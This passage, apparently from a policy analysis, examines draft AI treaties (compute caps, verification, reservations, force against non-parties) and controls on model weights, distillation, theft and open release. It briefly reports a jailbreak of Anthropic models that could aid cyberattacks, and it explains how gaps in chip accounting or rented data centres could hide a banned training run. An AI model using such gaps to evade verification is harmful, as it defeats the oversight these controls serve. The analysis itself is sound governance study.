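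A model trained above the cap would not necessarily be dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the level at which they expect current methods to become dangerous, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size would take 1,000 H100s almost eight months, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than three years. A developer with a small number of leaked chips could therefore violate the treaty within two weeks and still be far behind the leading developers.

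Better training methods would reduce this safety margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, 16 H100s could take 81 days to match a model that would now take them two years to train. Scher and colleagues give this as their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

### A reservation for military computing

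Suppose a state joins the MIRI agreement with a reservation that keeps its military computers off the register and closed to inspectors. (The states and numbers in this and the next two examples are invented.) The training cap would still apply to its armed forces, but with 5,000 H100s they could exceed it in just over two days, and other countries might never find out. An exemption from inspection could therefore be worth almost as much as an exemption from the cap.

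Since reservations are reciprocal, other parties could close their own military sites to the reserving state. That state could also use its monitored civilian chips for the military's routine work, which would free its hidden chips for training. India's uranium imports raised the same problem.

Scher and colleagues try to make such a reservation unnecessary. Under Article VII, sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, but would still need some verification. This is safer than a reservation because the technical body chooses the checks and can change them.

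Unlike other parties, the United States and China could still each block an inspection of a suspected secret site on their own territory, because such inspections require the Council's consensus. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers to detect cheating by the other.

### A non-party that makes its own chips

A factory in a non-party state that made 2,000 H100-equivalents a year would account for a negligible share of world production, but the chips it made in one year could perform 10²⁴ operations in six days. The state would have no duty to respect the cap.

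Refusing to sell equipment to a non-member would limit its ability to expand, which is *e* in the leakage formula, but would not stop it from using the machines it already had. Scher and colleagues find it reassuring that the supply chain is hard to copy. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, and two or three companies dominate the production of fast memory. These bottlenecks would probably keep most non-members from starting an industry, but would be less effective against one that already had a factory and a stock of parts.

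Article VI also lacks one of the Montreal Protocol's main tools, an express ban on buying from non-parties. The technical body must approve transfers of AI chips, so it could refuse such purchases. An express ban would warn the factory's owner more clearly that staying out would mean losing customers in every member country. Neither rule would stop the owner from selling to other non-parties.

This problem would be much larger in Belfield's agreement if China stayed out, since Huawei already sells AI chips there. The MIRI draft avoids it by making China a founding member, but that requires the two governments with the most to lose from a cap to agree.

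### A party that hosts outside users

In the third example, a company from a non-party rents a data centre with 50,000 H100s in a member country, as Chinese companies have rented chips in Malaysia. Used together, the chips could reach the cap in less than six hours. Even daily inspections would be too slow, so monitors would have to recognise a forbidden training run while it was happening.

The MIRI draft covers this case better than the other two. The host must prevent banned training by anyone within its jurisdiction, and there are monitors at the site regardless of the customer's nationality. The difficulty is knowing what the chips are being used for.

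In one approach that Scher and Thiergart describe, a site accounts for each chip's time to show that too little is unexplained for a violation to have occurred. At a site with 50,000 chips, leaving 1 percent of the work unexplained is equivalent to 500 chips running continuously, which could reach the cap in 23 days. The site could therefore have 99 percent of its work verified and still be unable to prove that it had complied.

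They also suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips (128 per group in their example), so that each group can run finished models but cannot join a large training run. By the MIRI figures, one such group could reach the cap alone in about three months, so the limit would need to be combined with other checks.

Remote access also weakens the incentive to join. A non-party's companies could use advanced chips while their government accepted no obligations, just as side agreements under the Basel Convention let American firms keep trading waste. In the threshold calculation, *v* would shrink to the extra value of having the chips at home. A ban on renting to outsiders would restore the incentive, but it would cost host countries income and encourage outsiders to make their own chips. Controls on chips also do not prevent a remote customer from taking home a copy of any model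 it has lawfully trained.

### Would states sign, and could anyone check?

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but expect this to change if leaders come to share their view of the danger. They propose that the United States and China begin with joint declarations, then exchange confidential information about their AI systems and data centres, and only later negotiate limits. Finke similarly assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Both proposals are therefore more useful for understanding what governments could do if they had such fears than for predicting whether they will have them.

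Verification is also technically difficult. Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied needed years of development, although inspectors with physical access could often be used instead. The blunt solution in Article VII of the MIRI draft is to switch off any chips whose use the technical body cannot verify. This would protect the cap, but the countries with the most chips would have to give up more to join.

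Scher and Thiergart mention an alternative that needs no treaty, at least in the short term. If strict export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, the United States could govern the most advanced AI through its own laws. Smuggling and rental by Chinese companies have since made this alternative less convincing, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months.

Both the MIRI draft and Belfield's agreement face objections about sovereignty. Belfield accepts that critics could see an unfair division between countries that are allowed advanced chips and those that are not, a common complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent losing access. Belfield replies that American controls already affect buyers worldwide, and that an agreement would at least let them regain access by meeting known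 conditions. This is a good answer only for countries that cannot buy chips now.

Belfield also acknowledged that a ban encourages smuggling, but wrote that the amount was small by most assessments. Later estimates of smuggling into China have greatly weakened that reply.

Other states would give up more control under the MIRI draft, since two governments could rewrite the treaty for everyone. Scher and colleagues answer that the United States and China would dominate any AI agreement, and that a small Council can act quickly. The Council could also admit more members. The argument about speed is strong because AI changes quickly, but it doesn't explain why a middle-sized country would accept future rules without a vote, a right to opt out or a way to leave without severe consequences. Finke ranks protecting sovereignty above ease of verification, partly because a state that feels trapped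 may break the agreement.

Another worry is that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think an unrestricted race is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

### Force against non-parties

Article XII lets a party act against any state, including a non-party, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or about to do so. The permitted measures include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, parties must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the threat has ended. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

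The required evidence could be weaker than it sounds, because Article II requires parties to assume that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. That assumption could apply to a non-party with 1,000 H100s after 12 days of training, even though it never accepted the limits and its model was less powerful than many already in use. The proportionality requirement should rule out bombing in such a case, but the party considering an attack would be the first to judge whether it was proportionate.

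Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force to stop dangerous technology, whether or not a treaty mentions it. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that a written rule makes deterrence clearer and allows the treaty to set limits on force. The treaty would require attackers to state their aims publicly and ban them from seizing territory, and the Council would review each action.

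That review offers little protection against the strongest members. It comes after the attack, and because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The legal basis for the attack is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and states have long disagreed about how far it permits earlier action. A promise among the parties not to retaliate cannot remove a non-party's right to defend itself.

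Force would also be a risky way to increase membership. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if an unlawful threat or use of force brought it about. Scher and colleagues intend Article XII to stop superintelligence, not to recruit members, but a government outside the agreement might find it hard to tell the difference. It could respond by joining, or by hiding its chips in smaller groups.

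## Model weights and access to models

The draft treaties mostly try to prevent dangerous models by limiting the chips and training that produce them. A finished model is a separate good and is much harder to control at a border. Anyone with a copy of its weights and enough chips can run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the weights are the valuable part because a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while a new set of weights requires another training run.

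A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. No customs officer sees it cross the border, and the sender keeps the original. Every recipient can make identical copies. A government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and the file does not wear out as a smuggled server eventually does.

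Model weights cost little to copy, so *e*, the outsiders' ability to expand supply in the leakage formula, is almost unlimited. With *s* at 0.02 and *d* at 0.6, the leakage rate is about 5 percent when *e* is 1.5 and 97 percent when *e* is 1,000. It approaches 100 percent as *e* grows, however small the outsiders' initial share. One state that allows publication, whether a non-party or a party with a reservation, can therefore supply everyone.

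This applies only to models of equal ability. If members withhold a model and outsiders publish an equally good one *T* months later, the restriction works until then and fails afterwards. Over a period of *H* months, average leakage is roughly

(H − T) / H

If published models trail closed ones by six months, and everyone the restriction excluded switches to the published model, published models replace 75 percent of the access the restriction blocks over two years. With a gap of 18 months, they replace 25 percent. Controls on weights therefore mainly delay access, and the length of the delay depends on the gap.

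### The American rule of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule would have created the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed (unpublished) models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the cap in the MIRI draft. It would also have applied the foreign direct product approach to weights. According to National Law Review, the rule could cover a model trained entirely abroad if the data centre used controlled chips.

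The Bureau of Industry and Security considered diversion a greater danger for weights than for chips, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. It thought some risk remained even when the recipient was a trusted company in an allied country. The rule therefore set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. It added no restrictions on using a model over a network, so foreign customers could benefit from American models without holding the weights.

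Published weights needed no licence. The bureau described this as its general practice, and there was little point in licensing exports of a file that anyone could download. But an American company that would have needed a licence to send a controlled model to some foreign customers could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights to everyone. Companies that earn money from closed models have a commercial reason not to do this, but other companies might have no such reason.

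The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published one. This spared companies from pointless restrictions, but it meant that any developer, including a foreign one, could free weaker American models from control by publishing a stronger one.

Nobody knows how well the control would have worked. Holland & Knight reports that the government never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026.

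### Control over a service

Leading American developers usually keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. This lets them refuse a customer, watch for misuse and cut off an account, which they can't do once the customer has the weights. OpenAI began blocking access from China in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. An ownership test closes the simplest way around a geographical ban, which is to open a subsidiary in Singapore, but it depends on customers telling the truth about who owns them.

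In June 2026, the American government restricted access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a reported "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

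The order probably relied on the Commerce Department's power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often used this power for chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former official Chris McGuire recalls that the previous administration generally exempted new technologies from this rule because of its effect on American business.

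It was also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, each use of the model, or the ability itself. The weights never left the company, so the case for calling the service an export is weaker than it would be for sending a file, unless the law treats access as a transfer of technology.

The government soon loosened the restrictions. On 26 June it allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were around 100 partners. Four days later the government dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos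 5, the stronger model for cybersecurity, was still limited to approved American institutions later in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The episode shows that a government can cut off access to a model worldwide within hours. But the restriction achieves little if customers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in saying so, and the government did not publish its evidence. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the availability of comparable models made the order hard to sustain.

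Such orders also give foreign customers a reason to look for alternatives, such as published models, which can't be switched off remotely once customers have downloaded them. At the G7 summit that June, President Macron of France warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" would harm its own AI companies as well as their customers.

### How far open models trail

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests models, estimated in May 2026 that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. In July it judged another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which it described as about six months older. But Opus 4.6 was released in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, a little over four months later. The gap in months therefore depends on the date one counts from as well as on the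 tests.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first on a major coding leaderboard in July 2026, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A single leaderboard is weak evidence of general ability, and a model can do well at coding while trailing in other areas. The comparison also covers only models that companies have released. If the best closed model is still in internal testing, models with published weights are further behind than the comparison suggests.

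Withholding a model when others are four to eight months behind gives its developer and the government some time to prepare, for example by repairing the software flaws it finds before everyone has a similar tool. For an agreement meant to keep an ability from outsiders for ten years, the same gap implies average leakage of about 93 to 97 percent.

Companies have adopted open models quickly. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60 percent of American requests in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure, which measures requests by the amount of text, is a poor guide to the whole market. Customers who use such a service are probably more willing than others to switch to a cheaper model, and large companies often buy directly from a developer. On the other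 hand, the figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model and trains another to imitate the answers. The developer never obtains the first model's weights, but may reproduce some of its abilities at much lower cost. Each request looks much like ordinary use, so the company selling access has to detect the pattern across many accounts.

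OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of taking American companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". Anthropic reported large distillation attempts against its models in October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Anthropic responded by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

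The strongest claim comes from a congressional investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which found, in a joint report with the House committee on China, that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the evidence, including federal investigations that identified Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers.

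The Chinese embassy in Washington said in November 2026 that it opposes politicising trade and technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In that general reply, the embassy neither admitted nor specifically denied distillation. By then American officials had threatened sanctions but had not punished any Chinese AI company over distillation.

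The public evidence is good enough to take the attempts seriously, since several companies and government bodies describe similar methods. But most of it comes from companies that lost business or from a government competing with China, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records. It is much less clear how much distillation contributes to the quality of Chinese models. Measuring this would require comparing models trained with and without the copied answers. The small gap between Chinese and American models does not show how much distillation contributed, because independent progress could also produce it. Companies also build on each other's models lawfully. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built one of its own models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

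Distillation limits what an agreement on weights could achieve. Even if a member kept every file secure, others could copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on answers the member sold lawfully. Refusing customers in non-member countries would help only if members could also detect resellers, which governments find difficult with chips too.

### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the whole model at once, so the gap between open and closed models does not limit what they obtain. There is little public evidence about how often this happens. A company may not notice the theft, because its own copy stays in place, and a company that does notice has reason not to disclose it.

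Theft also differs from publication in who benefits. A government that stole a leading model would probably keep it secret, so leakage would be confined to that government and the companies it chose to help. If the copy later appeared online, the effect would be the same as an open release. Every authorised recipient adds to this risk. If 20 organisations hold copies and each has a 2 percent chance of losing one in a year, the chance of at least one loss is

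1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ = 33 percent

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. (The numbers are only illustrations.) Over three years the chance rises to 70 percent.

### A reservation for open release

Suppose an agreement bans publishing the weights of models above a certain capability level, and one party enters a reservation that lets its companies publish them. Another party can object, but this doesn't protect it, because its citizens can still download the weights. Unlike Japan's shark exporters, a company that publishes a model doesn't need an exempt buyer.

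Such a reservation would be easier to defend legally in a broad agreement on chips, training and inspections, with publication as one clause, than in an agreement that dealt only with weights. Either way, negotiators would be wise to settle the question in the agreement itself rather than leave it to the general rules.

An agreement on AI models could copy CITES and treat a reserving state as a non-party for models, which would oblige the other parties to refuse its products. Such a ban could keep a published model out of offices that follow the law. The House report recommends barring Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and governments can enforce that through contracts. The ban would do almost nothing to stop a criminal from running the model on private machines. An import ban is therefore much better suited to avoiding dependence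 on foreign models than to preventing misuse.

As with other goods, whether to accept a reservation to the ban on publishing model weights depends on what the state would otherwise do. If China would stay out over this clause, admitting it with a reservation does no extra damage to the ban, since China could publish just as freely as a non-party, and it gains China's compliance on chips and inspections. But companies in the other member countries would then be giving up open release without keeping the models away from anyone, and they would press for the same exemption. For a ban on publication to work, every country able to train such a model must accept it, but the many other countries need not.

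A time limit would not make the exemption much safer. CITES rules apply in full to Indonesia once its two-year reservation ends, but a model published on the last day of a temporary exemption stays public. Any agreement would also have to grandfather in the models that are already public, and their number would never shrink.

A reservation for research could let a state give the weights only to approved laboratories, but they can still leak to the public if security is poor. In February 2023 the American company Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. It would be safer to let researchers work on the developer's machines, or to have the group grant exceptions to named laboratories that pass security checks.

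### The case for allowing publication

Cost is one reason to permit open release. According to Uren, companies can pay up to 30 times as much per unit of text for American models as for Chinese ones, though the comparison excludes the cost of running a model on their own machines. Users can also adapt an open model to their own data. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

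Publishing weights also helps outsiders scrutinize a model. Researchers can examine the weights directly and repeat a test on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a service. The House report warns that ordinary tests may still miss some risks in Chinese models, but Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system.

China and the United States, the two countries whose participation matters most, might both want an exemption for open release because each has its own interest in publishing model weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's open models with Huawei's telecoms business and explains that companies give away the weights and sell the products around them. In the United States, Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open-source models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

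The United States might also want a reservation for constitutional reasons. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it set a precedent by making a reservation to protect free speech from the covenant's ban on war propaganda.

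The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer gives up every later safeguard. Anthropic says it cannot make Fable 5 perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it also monitors use and keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It could do neither with a copy that someone else runs, and users can retrain such a copy to remove its refusals. These losses may be worth accepting for a model that helps people write ordinary software. But if a model makes it much easier to attack a power grid or design a pathogen, one release is enough to do harm that lower prices for everyone else do not undo.

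A delayed exception would keep many of the benefits. The group could allow publication of a model once testers had examined it and models of equal ability were already public. But a non-member could then force the limit up by publishing first, as under the January 2025 rule.

### When control of chips still helps

Leaked model weights can't be run without chips. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The benefit of limiting chips depends mainly on how many copies of the model a user needs to run.

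An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that takes up 1,000 gigabytes needs at least 13 of them:

1,000 / 80 = 12.5

A non-member with 13,000 H100s could run about 1,000 copies of a leaked model at once, while a group of members with 10 million could run about 770,000. The non-member would have an equally good model but could do far less of the work that depends on running many copies, such as monitoring a whole population's messages or running thousands of research projects in parallel. A shortage of chips would also slow its efforts to train a better model from the leaked one.

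Thirteen chips cost roughly $400,000 at the price Scher and colleagues used, and a group that small would stay off the MIRI draft's register. If one copy of a model is enough to find a serious flaw in widely used software, limits on chips offer almost no protection. Renting the chips abroad costs much less, and the data centre's operator may see only an ordinary customer running a finished model.

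The number of chips needed to run a model can also fall after it leaks. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the minimum to seven H100s, usually with some loss of quality, and distillation can transfer part of a large model's ability to a smaller one. A limit on chips that prevents wide use of a leaked model in its first year may therefore be much less effective a few years later.
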